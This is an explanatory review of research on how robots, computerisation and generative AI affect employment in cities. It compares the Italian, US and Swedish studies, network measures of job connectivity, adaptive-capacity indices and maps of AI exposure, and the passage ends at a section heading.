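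The study estimates that the overall employment rate fell in cities too. This doesn't support its summary, which describes the loss of low-skilled jobs in cities as offset by new work and a move towards better-paid occupations. The study's discussion is more cautious, suggesting that displaced workers more likely left the labour force than moved into skilled jobs, and warning that cities may widen the gap between the two groups.

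The share of skilled jobs can also rise without any new skilled jobs. If a city has 40 low-skilled, 30 middle-skilled and 30 high-skilled workers and loses 10 of the low-skilled jobs, the high-skilled share rises from 30 to 33 per cent. But the middle-skilled share would rise too, and it didn't clearly do so, so the number of skilled jobs may have grown somewhat. The survey data were provincial averages and did not follow the people who lost their jobs.

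The Italian study's evidence on cause and effect is weaker than that of the American and German studies. The researchers used earlier values of robot use to reduce the risk that falling employment had affected robot use, but they had no instrument from other countries. A few southern provinces also had surprisingly fast growth in robots per factory worker, probably because they had so few factory workers.

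#### What "urban" measures

Population is a rough proxy for non-routine mental work, especially in Italy, where cities have more factory work than in many other countries. The largest 10 per cent of provinces include Rome, Milan and Bologna, but also Bergamo and Brescia, which are known for manufacturing. A better test would separate large provinces with many offices from those with many factories.

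The OECD's *AI and automation are shifting skills and deepening regional labour shortages* reports that the gap in predicted automation risk between urban and rural areas exceeds 10 percentage points in Czechia, Hungary and Slovakia, and that differences in education explain most such gaps. These figures don't measure actual job losses, but they suggest that an urban advantage is often an advantage in education. The Italian equation adjusts for the shares of graduates and high-skilled workers, but this doesn't show whether those shares changed the effect of robots.

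In *Unveiling the automation*, Capello, Ciappei and Lenzi (2024) examined jobs and wages in Italian provinces from 2012 to 2019. They found that robots did the most harm to low-skilled workers in manufacturing regions outside the large cities, where the wage gap between groups of workers also widened. The gap widened in cities too, because skilled jobs grew there. These results are consistent with some protection in cities, but the worst-affected places were both less urban and heavily reliant on manufacturing, so either or both differences could explain the greater harm.

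### The direct test

None of these studies estimates how the effect of robots varied with a place's share of graduates, analytic work or non-routine work. The Italian comparison comes closest to test (c), but it used population instead of these measures and found no clear sign that population limited job losses.

Much of the necessary data already exists. Acemoglu and Restrepo have measures of robot exposure, education and routine work for all 722 commuting zones. They control for education and routine work, but in their main results they don't estimate whether the effect of exposure varies with either. Dauth and colleagues split German areas by union membership, and a similar split by the share of non-routine mental work would give a first answer.

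The answer might still be imprecise, because the most exposed places are mostly car towns. To estimate e well, researchers would need enough places with many robots, some with many analysts and some with few. They would also have to measure the share of analysts before the robots arrived, because losing factory jobs raises that share even if a city gains no analysts, as may have happened in Detroit.

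## How cities reabsorb displaced workers

A city can keep its residents in work either by losing few jobs to machines or by replacing lost jobs quickly. Most research on computers and robots measures the combined effect of both, as a change in total employment. Other studies focus on replacement, examining whether employers create new kinds of work and whether displaced workers can move into safer jobs nearby or have to leave the city.

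### New kinds of work

US statistical agencies keep lists of job titles and revise them every decade or so. Lin (2009), in *Technological Adaptation, Cities, and New Work*, compared successive lists to find new jobs, excluding old jobs that had only been renamed. Of the roughly 30,900 titles on the 2000 list, 840 were new, including web designer and chat room host.

Census data group workers only by broader occupation, so Lin assumed that the workers in each occupation were spread evenly across its job titles. In 2000, 29 of the 30 job titles for network systems and data communication analysts were new, so about 97 per cent of these analysts counted as doing new work. By this measure, 4.4 per cent of US workers in 2000 had a kind of job not on the 1990 list.

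New work was more common in cities that already had many college graduates and a wide variety of industries. If a city's initial share of graduates was one standard deviation higher, a worker there was about 0.6 percentage points more likely to do new work than a similar worker elsewhere. For industry variety, the difference was 0.2 points. Lin found similar results for people who had recently moved from another state and for those who hadn't, which is some evidence against the explanation that inventive people prefer such cities.

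The new jobs mostly did not suit the clerks and assemblers who were losing theirs. In 1990 and 2000, college graduates were much more likely than others to do new work, which paid over 30 per cent more than existing work paid similar people.

#### The reversal after 1980

In *Technology Shocks and Urban Evolutions*, Berger and Frey used Lin's data to test whether a city's mix of tasks also matters. They call non-routine mental work "cognitive" and measure it in each of 363 US cities as the share of workers in the quarter of jobs that were most cognitive in 1970. Those jobs include scientist, lawyer and financial manager.

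Cities with more cognitive work had a smaller share of workers in new kinds of jobs than other cities in the 1970s, but a larger share in the 1980s and 1990s. Berger and Frey attribute this change to the shift from early computers, which still created routine jobs such as reservation clerks at remote terminals, to personal computers. Personal computers took over much of this routine work, and more of the new job titles were for workers like software engineers and database administrators. Pottsville, a Pennsylvania town that had depended on coal and textiles, was among the fastest cities to add new work before 1980 but among the slowest afterwards, while the opposite happened in Champaign, Illinois.

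Berger and Frey estimate that a city with 10 percentage points more cognitive work in 1970 gained 1.6 points in its share of workers in new jobs after 1980, relative to other cities and to the 1970s. Pittsburgh and Philadelphia differed by about 10 points in cognitive work. Part of the gain made up for cognitive cities' earlier disadvantage, so their average lead after 1980 was smaller than 1.6 points. Individual cities could still differ a lot. In 2000, 7.4 per cent of San Francisco's workers were in jobs that hadn't existed in 1990, compared with 2.7 per cent in the small city of Indiana, Pennsylvania.

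The measure has a similar weakness to the city risk scores, because it gives each occupation the same proportion of new work everywhere. A city with many software engineers therefore scores high on new work, even if its own employers invented none. The estimate fell to about a third of its original size when Berger and Frey adjusted for workers' education, industry and other traits. They regard the smaller estimate as a lower bound, since new work may attract educated people.

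New work also doesn't necessarily add to a city's total employment, since an employer may create one new job for every old one it cuts. There is some evidence from population data that these cities did grow. Cities with 10 points more cognitive work in 1970 had a population increase of about 18 per cent relative to other cities after 1980. But among cities that relied heavily on manufacturing, the estimated increase was much smaller and could be due to chance. Berger and Frey think this is because those cities differed less from each other in cognitive work.

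Cities with more cognitive work had slightly less new work in service occupations after 1980. Many displaced workers without a degree ended up in these occupations, so the overall growth in new work probably did little for them directly.

### Moves into safer jobs

Displaced workers can move into existing kinds of jobs that are harder to automate, not only into new kinds. Czaller, Eriksson and Lengyel, in *Reducing automation risk through career mobility*, studied such moves in Sweden from 2005 to 2013, using records for a random tenth of the workforce. They took each occupation's probability of automation from Frey and Osborne's study.

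Sweden's three largest cities, Stockholm, Gothenburg and Malmö, had about half of the country's employees but accounted for 58 per cent of all new jobs in this period and 65 per cent of new low-risk ones. Employment grew by nearly 12 per cent in these cities and fell by about 1 per cent in the smallest regions.

#### Separating the city from the people in it

Workers in a city may move to lower-risk occupations more often because the city offers more openings, or because able and ambitious people choose to live there. To separate the two explanations, Czaller and colleagues compared the same person's moves in different places. If an accountant worked in a small town for four years and then in Stockholm for five, they compared how often she moved to a lower-risk occupation in each place. They assumed that her ability and ambition stayed the same, so these couldn't explain a difference.

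Czaller and colleagues also left out the year a worker moved to a new city. A city with more jobs at low risk of automation gives newcomers a one-off chance to get one, and the researchers wanted to know whether people kept switching to safer jobs after settling in.

Working in one of the three cities raised the odds of moving to a lower-risk occupation, rather than staying in the same one, by 19.5 per cent. The absolute effect is modest. About 5.1 per cent of workers in small regions made such a move in a typical year, so a fifth more would be about one extra worker in a hundred. Working in the cities also raised the odds of a larger move, one that cut a worker's risk by at least 10 percentage points, by about 21 per cent.

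Much of the advantage came from having other employers nearby. Workers in the three cities had 35 per cent higher odds of moving to safer work at a different firm, and 20 per cent higher odds of doing so within the same firm.

The method depends on people who worked in more than one type of region, who made up only 12 per cent of the sample. They were younger and more often had a degree, so the result may not apply to a 55-year-old clerk who has never left Malmö. The method also can't rule out that people move to Stockholm just when they become more ambitious.

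#### Who gained

Working in the three cities raised the odds of moving to a lower-risk occupation more for some groups than for others, as the table shows.

| Group | Increase in odds |
|---|---|
| Men | 37% |
| Women | 24% |
| College degree | 42% |
| No college degree | 18% |

Immigrants seemed to benefit least. Czaller and colleagues suggest this is because employers often don't recognise foreign qualifications and may discriminate. An earlier version of the study, *Automation risk along individual careers* (Czaller, Eriksson and Lengyel, 2020), covered all Swedish workers and was less encouraging about people without a degree. It found that they reduced their automation risk only when they moved to a city, while graduates kept reducing theirs afterwards.

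These results cover people who changed occupation for any reason, and most of them had probably not lost a job to a machine. Many of the moves were between similar jobs, such as from cashier to salesperson. "Safer" jobs are those with a lower probability of automation in estimates from 2013, before generative AI could do part of a programmer's work.

#### Specialised or broad skills

More recent research suggests that the specialisation often attributed to successful cities may not help people change jobs. *Navigating the skill diversity frontier* (Carpanelli, Duszynski and Stephany, 2026) compared workers who were equally specialised but differed in the breadth of their other skills. Those with broader skills were more likely to win promotion, learn new skills and move into occupations less exposed to automation. Specialisation was more closely linked to working in a well-paid occupation.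 The study compares workers, not cities, but it suggests that a city of narrow experts could be prosperous even if those experts would struggle to move into new jobs.

### Links between occupations

How easily a displaced worker finds another job also depends on which other occupations the city has. A bookkeeper can fairly easily become a payroll clerk, but not a welder. *Universal resilience patterns in labor markets* (Moro, Frank and colleagues, 2021) measures a whole city's resilience on this basis, with methods ecologists use to study how species depend on each other.

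They described each occupation by its ratings on 232 skills and other characteristics in O*NET, and calculated how similar each pair of occupations is, from 0 to 1. A city's network contains every occupation that has any workers there. An occupation's *embeddedness* is the sum of its similarities to the others, and the city's *job connectivity* is

connectivity = (sum of squared embeddedness) / (sum of embeddedness)

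Suppose a town has only bookkeepers, payroll clerks and welders. The two office jobs have a similarity of 0.8 with each other and 0.2 with welding. Leaving out each job's similarity to itself, embeddedness is 1.0 for each office job and 0.4 for welding, and connectivity is 2.16 / 2.4 = 0.9. Adding billing clerks, with a similarity of 0.8 to the other office jobs and 0.2 to welding, raises connectivity to 1.68, while adding dancers instead, with a similarity of 0.1 to every other job, raises it only to 0.92.

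#### The simulated shock

Moro and colleagues then built a model in which jobs end at a constant rate and unemployed people find new ones, more easily in occupations similar to their last. In the long run, the share of workers with a job is

employed share = 1 / (1 + (λ / (α × connectivity))^(1/(1−γ)))

where λ is the rate at which jobs end, α is how readily employers and job seekers find each other, and γ is the weight of vacancies in that process. If γ is 0.5 and λ / (α × connectivity) is 0.25, about 94 per cent of workers have a job. Halving the connectivity lowers this to 80 per cent.

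One simulation of automation eliminated every occupation whose probability of automation was above 0.4 in Frey and Osborne's list. Everyone in those occupations lost their jobs at once, and nobody could enter them again. Burlington in Vermont and Bloomington in Indiana lost similar shares of their jobs at first, but Burlington then recovered while unemployment in Bloomington kept rising. Burlington recovered because its remaining jobs were still closely connected, so more of its displaced workers could move into them.

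Moro and colleagues acknowledge that whole occupations rarely disappear like this. The model also leaves out several ways a city can recover, because its workers never retrain or move away and its employers never create new occupations.

#### The test against the 2008 recession

Moro and colleagues tested their measure on real job losses by comparing US cities' connectivity in 2007 with peak unemployment in the recession that began that December. Better-connected cities had lower peak unemployment, but connectivity alone explained only about 5 per cent of the variation. City size explained about 3 per cent.

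A regression with city size, the number of occupations and how evenly workers were spread over them explained 19 per cent of the variation, and adding connectivity raised this to 23 per cent. But connectivity then had a large negative coefficient (−3.95), and the number of occupations had a positive one of similar size (4.01). This often happens when two variables are closely correlated, and here a city with more occupations automatically has more links between them. The regression is therefore weak evidence that the links themselves protected workers.

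The result was clearer for how evenly workers were spread across occupations. Cities with a more even spread had lower peak unemployment, which is evidence against the idea that specialised cities are more resilient.

The recession was also a different kind of shock from automation. A construction worker who lost a job in 2009 could return to the same occupation when building resumed, but a typist replaced by software can't expect typing jobs to come back.

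### People who move away

Displaced workers can also look for work elsewhere. *Local Shocks and Internal Migration* (Faber, Sarto and Tabellini, 2022) compares how robots and Chinese imports affected the populations of US local labour markets. Both greatly reduced factory employment, but only robots led to a sizeable fall in population.

Faber and colleagues' explanation is that robots also led to job losses in local industries outside manufacturing, while imports did not. A machinist replaced by a robot may therefore find that nearby shops and warehouses are cutting jobs too, while one who loses a job to imports may still find work there. In their model, the difference depends on how much each shock lowers firms' costs and how closely the affected industries are linked to other industries.

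Migration makes it harder to judge a city's resilience from its employment rate. Two cities might each have 100,000 working-age residents, 70,000 of them employed, and each lose 5,000 jobs. If everyone stays in the first city, its employment rate falls from 70 to 65 per cent. If 5,000 of the people without work leave the second, its rate falls only to 68.4 per cent (65,000 / 95,000). The second city seems more resilient, although it lost the same number of jobs and also lost 5,000 residents.

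The main US estimates of the effect of robots use this rate, so they understate job losses in the most exposed places if people left those places. Unemployment rates, which Moro and colleagues used for the recession, have the same problem.

Migration can be good for the people who move, even if it leaves the city smaller. But not everyone can do it. Older workers who lose their jobs are less likely to relocate, retrain or change occupation, according to research reviewed by Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*

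### Adaptive capacity

Manning and Aguirre tried to estimate which workers could cope best if AI took their jobs. Their index of *adaptive capacity* covers 356 occupations with about 96 per cent of the US workforce, and gives equal weight to four things:

- typical savings, excluding homes, businesses and vehicles, and after subtracting unsecured debt;
- how similar the occupation's skills are to those of other occupations, especially large and growing ones;
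- how densely packed with jobs the areas are where its workers tend to live;
- the share of its workers aged 55 or over, which lowers the score.

The result is a percentile. A score of 75 means that the occupation's average worker has more adaptive capacity than 75 per cent of US workers.

Manning and Aguirre base their index partly on work by Moretti and Yi, who found that people who lost their jobs when firms closed did better at finding new work in larger labour markets. The advantage was greatest for college graduates and people with specialised skills. The evidence on whether education itself protects displaced workers is mixed. One study Manning and Aguirre cite found that those with a bachelor's degree lost about 20 per cent of their wages, compared with 3 per cent for those who hadn't finished high school, while another found smaller losses among the more educated.

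#### Who is exposed and who could adapt

Manning and Aguirre combined the index with existing estimates of the share of each occupation's work that large language models, the technology behind AI chatbots, could help with. Of the 37.1 million people in the most exposed quarter of the workforce, 26.5 million were in occupations with above-median adaptive capacity and 6.1 million were in occupations in the bottom quarter. These four occupations are all highly exposed.

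| Occupation | AI exposure | Adaptive capacity | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing managers | 60% | 100 | 385,000 |
| Information security analysts | 54% | 97 | 179,000 |
| General office clerks | 50% | 22 | 2.5 million |
| Secretaries and administrative assistants (excluding legal, medical and executive) | 59% | 14 | 1.7 million |

Most of the 6.1 million workers are in clerical and administrative jobs, and about 86 per cent are women, according to Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) in *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*.

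The high scores of many exposed workers reflect savings more than transferable skills. Across occupations, AI exposure has a correlation of 0.59 with savings but only 0.23 with skill transferability. Savings help people pay their bills and look for work longer, but Manning and Aguirre found little evidence that savings lead to better-paid jobs. A marketing manager with large savings may cope well with a year out of work even if the city has no similar jobs.

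#### Which places have the most vulnerable workers

Across 927 US metropolitan and micropolitan areas, the share of workers with both high exposure and low adaptive capacity ranges from 2.4 to 6.9 per cent and averages 3.9. It is highest in college towns such as Laramie, Wyoming, and Stillwater, Oklahoma, and in state capitals such as Springfield, Illinois, and Carson City, Nevada. The share is 2.9 per cent in San Jose and 3.1 in Seattle.

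College towns have plenty of analytic work, and some, such as Ithaca, are among the safest places in Frank and colleagues' ranking. But universities and state governments also employ many clerks and secretaries. Professors and researchers can therefore lower a town's average risk without making it easier for its office staff to find new jobs.

The differences between places are fairly small. Nine in ten areas fall between 3.1 and 5.2 per cent, a gap of about 2,100 workers in a city with 100,000 jobs. Large cities have the largest number of vulnerable workers.

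The local figures are also a weaker measure of local opportunities than they appear, because Manning and Aguirre calculated each occupation's score nationally. An office clerk gets the same adaptive capacity score in Laramie as in New York. Even the density part of the index is an average over all the places where the country's office clerks work. San Jose's low figure means that it has fewer people in vulnerable occupations, not that a clerk there would find another job more easily.

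#### When related jobs disappear together

Most research on displaced workers covers people who lost their jobs in local events such as factory closures, while similar jobs survived elsewhere. Manning and colleagues therefore warn that their index may work best for isolated layoffs. If AI affects many related occupations at once, the number of jobs left may matter more than a worker's savings or skills.

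The formula for skill transferability shows why:

transferability = sum of (jobs × growth factor × similarity) / sum of (jobs × growth factor)

The sums cover the occupations a worker could move to, and the growth factor is 1.1 for an occupation that the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects to grow by 10 per cent. Suppose a data analyst could move to two occupations. One has a similarity of 0.9, 100,000 jobs and expected growth of 10 per cent. The other has a similarity of 0.5, 300,000 jobs and an expected decline of 10 per cent. The analyst's score is (99,000 + 135,000) / (110,000 + 270,000), or about 0.62. If AI also eliminates the first occupation, the score falls to 0.5, the similarity of the remaining one.

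The formula accounts for official growth projections but not for whether AI also threatens the other occupations. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) makes a similar criticism of exposure scores, which usually assess each job separately. It warns that large losses in a key group of occupations could cut off the routes workers use to move from one kind of job to another.

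This matters most for cities with a lot of non-routine mental work. When computers replaced clerks, these cities could offer a growing number of jobs in analysis, design and management to people with the right education. If AI reduces demand for analysts, designers and programmers at the same time, a displaced analyst in San Jose may find that the many similar occupations nearby are all shedding workers too.

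## How generative AI changes which cities are exposed

A city's risk score combines its mix of jobs with a score for each occupation. Generative AI changes the occupation scores but not the job mix. Language models can draft reports, write code and summarise research, tasks that economists classed as non-routine when computers needed explicit rules for everything they did, but they can't stack shelves or bathe a patient. On a scale that covers only generative AI, analysts therefore score high and shop workers score low.

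Suppose that, in the earlier example, production and retail workers have an AI score of 0.2, analysts 0.6 and carers 0.2. City A now scores 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.28, and City B, which has more analysts, scores 0.40. City A had the higher score with the earlier probabilities of computerisation (0.56 compared with 0.32).

The cities differ in only 30 per cent of their jobs, which are in production and retail in City A and in analysis in City B. The gap between them is therefore

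E_B − E_A = 0.3 × (analysts' score − production and retail workers' score)

This gap was −0.24 and is now 0.12. The two cities' ranking reverses once analysts score higher than production and retail workers, even if nobody in either city changes jobs.

The old scores were probabilities that machines could do a whole job, while the new ones are shares of a job's work that AI could do or speed up. This means only the cities' rankings are comparable, and the halving of City A's score doesn't show that its jobs are twice as safe.

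### How AI exposure scores are made

Several maps of AI exposure use ratings from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning, Mishkin and Rock, 2023). According to *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), 2026), human experts and the language model GPT-4 each rated the tasks in every occupation by whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes, either directly or with additional software built around the model.

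An occupation's score depends on how much weight the software-assisted tasks get. For example, a model could speed up three of an occupation's ten equally important tasks directly and four more with extra software. The occupation's score is then 0.3 if the software-assisted tasks don't count, 0.5 if they count half, and 0.7 if they count fully.

Frey and Osborne asked whether machines could do all of an occupation's tasks, and treated originality and social intelligence as obstacles. Eloundou and co-authors asked only whether generative AI could save time on each task. By their measure, a lawyer who can draft a contract in half the time is exposed, even if she uses the time saved to take on more clients. Their ratings also leave out robots, which Frey and Osborne meant their probabilities to include.

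The economist Michael Webb used patents instead of expert ratings. Muro, Whiton and Maxim (2019), in *What Jobs Are Affected by AI?*, describe the method, which has four steps:

1. Find AI patents by searching for terms such as "neural network" (Webb found about 16,400).
2. Extract pairs of verbs and objects from the patents, such as "diagnose disease".
3. Look for similar pairs in O*NET's descriptions of each occupation's tasks, such as a doctor's task of diagnosing a patient's condition.
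4. Add up the matches, giving more weight to patents' commonest pairs and to tasks that are frequent and important in the job.

The final scores show how many standard deviations each occupation is above or below the average. Market research analysts score 3.03 and restaurant cooks −1.37. The patents date from before 2020, so they reflect what inventors wanted AI to do then, including recognising images and controlling machines. Production workers therefore score well above average (0.84), while office and administrative workers score below it (−0.34). Some similar jobs get very different scores, such as computer programmers (1.96) and web developers (−0.07).

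### Maps of AI exposure, 2019 to 2026

Muro, Whiton and Maxim, at the Brookings Institution, a US research organisation, were early to show that AI might affect different places from earlier automation. They averaged Webb's scores over the jobs in each metro area. Among the 100 largest, San Jose came first, with 0.20, and Seattle came fifth. Las Vegas, which had a high predicted risk in Frank and colleagues' ranking, came 98th, with −0.16. The resort town of Myrtle Beach also had a high predicted risk but low exposure to AI.

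Some less analytic cities also ranked high. Bakersfield, a Californian centre for farming and logistics, came second, and Detroit was level with Seattle at 0.10. Webb's scores gave high exposure to both engineers and factory workers, which raised the rankings of technology centres and manufacturing towns.

Feng and Rutherford (2022), in *The Dynamic Resilience of Urban Labour Networks*, tested how much the choice of scores matters by calculating automation exposure for about 380 US cities with both Frey and Osborne's probabilities and Webb's scores. With Frey and Osborne's probabilities, larger cities had lower exposure, and college towns such as Ithaca and Ann Arbor had unusually low exposure for their size. With Webb's AI scores, larger cities had higher exposure (a correlation of 0.40). Exposure based on Webb's separate scores for robots and ordinary software showed no relationship with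 city size.

The job data and the calculation were the same each time, so the scores alone reversed the result. Other maps weight occupations by their share of local jobs, but Feng and Rutherford wanted to know how technology might spread between similar occupations. They gave more weight to occupations closely related to many others, then multiplied that weight by the logarithm of the number of workers. If two occupations have equal links, one with 10,000 workers counts only twice as much as one with 100. Their figures therefore describe which occupations could pass a technology on more than how many people it would reach.

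The OECD (2024) estimated exposure to generative AI in regions of 35 countries in *Job Creation and Local Economic Development*. It counted workers as exposed if generative AI could let them do many of their tasks twice as fast. On average, 32 per cent of urban workers and 21 per cent of rural workers were exposed. The share was 45 per cent in Stockholm and Prague, but only 13 per cent in Cauca, a rural region of Colombia. Some of the most exposed regions had previously seemed at fairly low risk of automation.

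In February 2025, Brookings' *The geography of generative AI's workforce impacts* applied the ratings by Eloundou and co-authors to US metros and counties. It estimated that generative AI could change at least half the tasks of 43 per cent of workers in San Jose and 31 per cent in Las Vegas. The average was 35 per cent in metropolitan areas and 30 per cent elsewhere. Within California, the share ranged from 42.8 per cent in Santa Clara County, which includes San Jose, to 26.7 per cent in rural Mono County.

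According to the method note, Brookings calculated these percentages by multiplying each occupation's average exposure rating by local employment and adding up the results. They may therefore not show the share of workers with at least half of their tasks exposed. If every worker in a city had 43 per cent of their tasks exposed, this method would give 43 per cent, although no worker would have half of their tasks exposed.

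More recent maps use other kinds of data. *The political geography of AI exposure* (Muro, Jones and Methkupally, 2026) uses records of what people do with Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. The underlying measure gives uses in which Claude completes a task with little human input twice the weight of uses in which a person works with it. Exposure was 13 to 17 per cent in places such as Massachusetts, New York, California and Washington, D.C., and 10 to 11 per cent in Nevada, Mississippi, Wyoming and North Dakota. These figures are lower than the 2025 ones partly because a task counts only if people already use Claude for it.

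Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, rated nearly 2,900 skills by how much generative AI could change them. It used job advertisements from the year to May 2026 to calculate the share of exposed skills in a typical advertisement in each of 386 metro areas. San Jose scored highest, at 59, followed by Seattle, Washington DC, San Francisco and Austin. The top ten also included Lexington Park in Maryland and Huntsville in Alabama, which have many defence engineers. Places such as Gettysburg, Pennsylvania, where many advertisements are for factory, health care and shop jobs, had the lowest scores, at about 40.

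Job advertisements only show which workers employers are looking for. If San Jose's employers stopped hiring programmers but kept all the ones they had, the city's score would fall even though its workers were as exposed as before.

All the US maps since 2019 put San Jose or its county at or near the top, but they aren't independent evidence, because they use similar methods. Each gives an occupation or sector the same exposure everywhere, then applies it to the local mix of jobs. Some also share data. Brookings' 2025 map uses the ratings by Eloundou and co-authors, and Anthropic's measure counts a task only if those ratings suggest AI could speed it up.

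### From exposure to predicted job loss

*Will Wired Belts Become the New Rust Belts?* goes further and predicts how many jobs each US metro could lose. Digital Planet, a research centre at Tufts University, published the estimates in 2026 and explains the calculation in *AI and the Emerging Geography of American Job Risk Methodology*.

The researchers started with data on how often people use Claude and Microsoft's Copilot for different work activities, relative to how common those activities are in the economy. These data show which activities people use AI for most, but not what share of the work AI already does. The researchers therefore assumed that the most affected tasks were 25 per cent automated and scaled the others to match.

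They then assumed that automation of every task follows the same S-shaped curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again. If p is the share of a task that AI already does, the future share comes from

future odds = e^5 × p / (1 − p)

where odds are the share automated divided by the share not automated, and e^5 is about 148. The number 5 is how far the researchers chose to move along the curve. The table shows what this does to tasks at different starting points.

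| Share automated now | Predicted share |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 13% |
| 1% | 60% |
| 10% | 94% |
| 25% | 98% |

The researchers then estimated how many jobs would be lost as tasks were automated. For each occupation, they calculated how much work would remain and whether it would need more or less expertise. If AI takes over the easy parts of a job, for example, the remaining work is harder and fewer people are qualified to do it. They put both changes into an equation that the economists Autor and Thompson had fitted to employment changes over recent decades. Finally, they lowered the predicted losses for occupations that involve physical activity and applied the results to each metro area's mix of jobs.

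In the main estimate, 9.3 million of 151 million US jobs, about 6 per cent, are at risk over the next two to five years. San Jose has the highest predicted share of jobs at risk of any major metro, and Washington, Durham, San Francisco, Seattle, Austin and Boston are also near the top. Ithaca, which had one of the lowest risk scores in Frank and colleagues' ranking, is now among the 25 metros with the highest predicted losses.

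Nobody has observed the job losses estimated in the American AI Jobs Risk Index, although the Fletcher School at Tufts, which houses Digital Planet, describes the index in *Fletcher's Digital Planet launches American AI Jobs Risk Index* as measuring "actual vulnerability to job loss". The estimates range from 2.7 to 19.5 million jobs, depending on how fast employers adopt AI, and they leave out any new jobs that AI creates. The timing is also uncertain because the methodology gives no fixed way to convert movement along the curve into years, so the period of two to five years doesn't come from the calculation itself.

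The results are also very sensitive to small differences in current use. If AI now does 1 per cent of a task, the calculation predicts that 60 per cent of it will be automated, but if AI does 0.1 per cent, the prediction is only 13 per cent. If Claude and Copilot users are unusually likely to be programmers or writers, the calculation will exaggerate losses in the cities where they work. The ranking is therefore more credible than the number of jobs, but it is still a prediction and can pass only test (a).

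### Why the reversal is only partial

The gap between large and small places is modest. Brookings' estimates for metropolitan and other areas differ by 5 percentage points. Frank and colleagues' scores for the 50 largest and 50 smallest cities also differ by about 5 points, but in the opposite direction. Indeed's average score is 44, only about 4 points above the minimum, so most metros have fairly similar scores and a few technology centres stand out.

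Clerical work is exposed under most of the old and new scores, though Webb's patent scores put office work below average in exposure. Brookings notes that generative AI threatens the routine tasks of customer service and clerical staff as well as the work of analysts.

In a third city, City C, half the workers are clerks, 20 per cent are analysts and 30 per cent are carers. If clerks had an old probability of 0.9 and now have an AI score of 0.5, City C scored 0.56 before, the same as City A, and now scores 0.43, slightly more than City B. A city that depends on routine office work therefore ranks high for exposure on both measures. Cities with many factory, shop and restaurant workers become relatively safer.

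Clerical jobs also appear to remain vulnerable. The BLS projects that office and administrative employment will fall by 3.9 per cent between 2024 and 2034, a loss of about 762,000 jobs.

A high exposure score also doesn't show whether AI will replace workers or help them. In August 2026, BLS combined five sets of AI scores, including those by Eloundou and co-authors, to sort occupations into four exposure categories, but it warned that the categories don't separate automation from augmentation, in which AI helps people do their work. According to TechInformed, a trade publication, BLS expects computer and mathematical jobs to grow by 7 per cent between 2025 and 2035, compared with nearly 4 per cent for all jobs. It expects data scientist jobs to grow by 35 per cent, partly because of demand for AI systems. San Jose could therefore gain jobs even if it is the most exposed city.

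The scores may also understate what AI can do now. BLS notes that the three sets based on AI's theoretical capabilities assume technology available no later than mid-2023. Most of the five sets focus on language and leave out image and video generation. They also treat an occupation's tasks as independent, so they don't show whether one task that AI can't do would keep a person in the job.

### Whether "non-routine" still describes what machines can't do

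Language models learn from examples, so nobody has to write down the rules for a good summary or a working program. Many analytic tasks are still non-routine in Autor and colleagues' sense, but this no longer means machines can't do them.

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, measures their progress by the length of the tasks they can complete. A model's *time horizon* is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that, in METR's original results, the length of tasks the leading models could complete doubled every four months. In November 2026, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. It found that the capabilities models need for AI research were still improving rapidly but were getting harder to measure (Kinniment,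 Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

Newsroom America reports that AI models do less well on tasks that require judgement than on coding. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One explanation is that developers improve models through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. This training is easier when a computer can check the answer, as it can for much of coding and mathematics, than when success is hard to define or takes years to confirm.

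Whether a task's result is easy to check may now be a better guide to what AI can do than whether someone can write down the task's rules. A software developer can run a program to see if it works, but a research director may not know for years whether a project was a good choice. Both do non-routine analytic work, so a city's share of such work doesn't show how much of that work AI can do well.

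Tests can also exaggerate what AI does in ordinary jobs. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts based on METR's results with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The forecast length of tasks that AI can complete 80 per cent of the time was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam criticises extrapolations from METR's measurements, not the measurements themselves, but the gap is a reason not to assume that an analyst is easy to replace just because models do well on tests. A 50 per cent success rate would also be too low for many employers.

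### Whether interpersonal work is still protected

Non-routine mental work includes interactive tasks as well as analytic ones, so a city's managers, teachers and negotiators might still protect it even if AI replaced many of its analysts. Webb's scores give this view some support, since teaching, sales, social services and personal care all have below-average AI exposure. Digital Planet also predicts that health care and social assistance will lose 3.6 per cent of jobs, compared with about 18 per cent in the information industry.

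But many of these jobs involve physical work as well as dealing with people. On Digital Planet's 0-to-100 exposure scale, nursing assistants score 18 and massage therapists 12. These scores may be low because a language model can't do physical tasks such as lifting a patient out of bed, even if it can talk with the patient. They are therefore weak evidence that contact with people protects a job by itself.

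Interpersonal jobs that depend mostly on speaking and writing have much higher scores. Public relations managers score 92.5, fundraising managers 87.5, and sales representatives for many kinds of services 86.7. Some of this exposure may mean that AI will help workers rather than replace them. For example, AI can draft a fundraiser's letters, but a major donor may still want to meet a person.

Customer service is the clearest case in which dealing with people all day may not protect a job from automation. BLS projects in *Artificial intelligence, information technology, and employment, 2024–34* that the number of customer service representatives will fall. TechInformed reports that BLS expects better speech and language processing to let computers handle more of their conversations with customers. Representatives rarely need to be in the same room as the customer.

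Physical presence may therefore protect interpersonal jobs more than interaction does. A city with large hospitals would then be less exposed than one with many call centres and sales offices, even if both had the same share of interpersonal work.

Teaching falls between these two cases. Webb's scores put education occupations below average for exposure, but Digital Planet predicts that educational services will lose 8.3 per cent of jobs, more than the national average. It attributes the risk mainly to grading, administration and online training, so in college towns, office staff may be more at risk than lecturers who teach in person.

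## What has happened to jobs in AI-exposed cities so far

San Jose, Seattle and Washington rank near the top on maps of AI exposure, but a high score doesn't show whether a city has lost jobs. That requires employment data, which are most complete for the AI that firms used in the 2010s and much less complete for the years since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

### AI before chatbots

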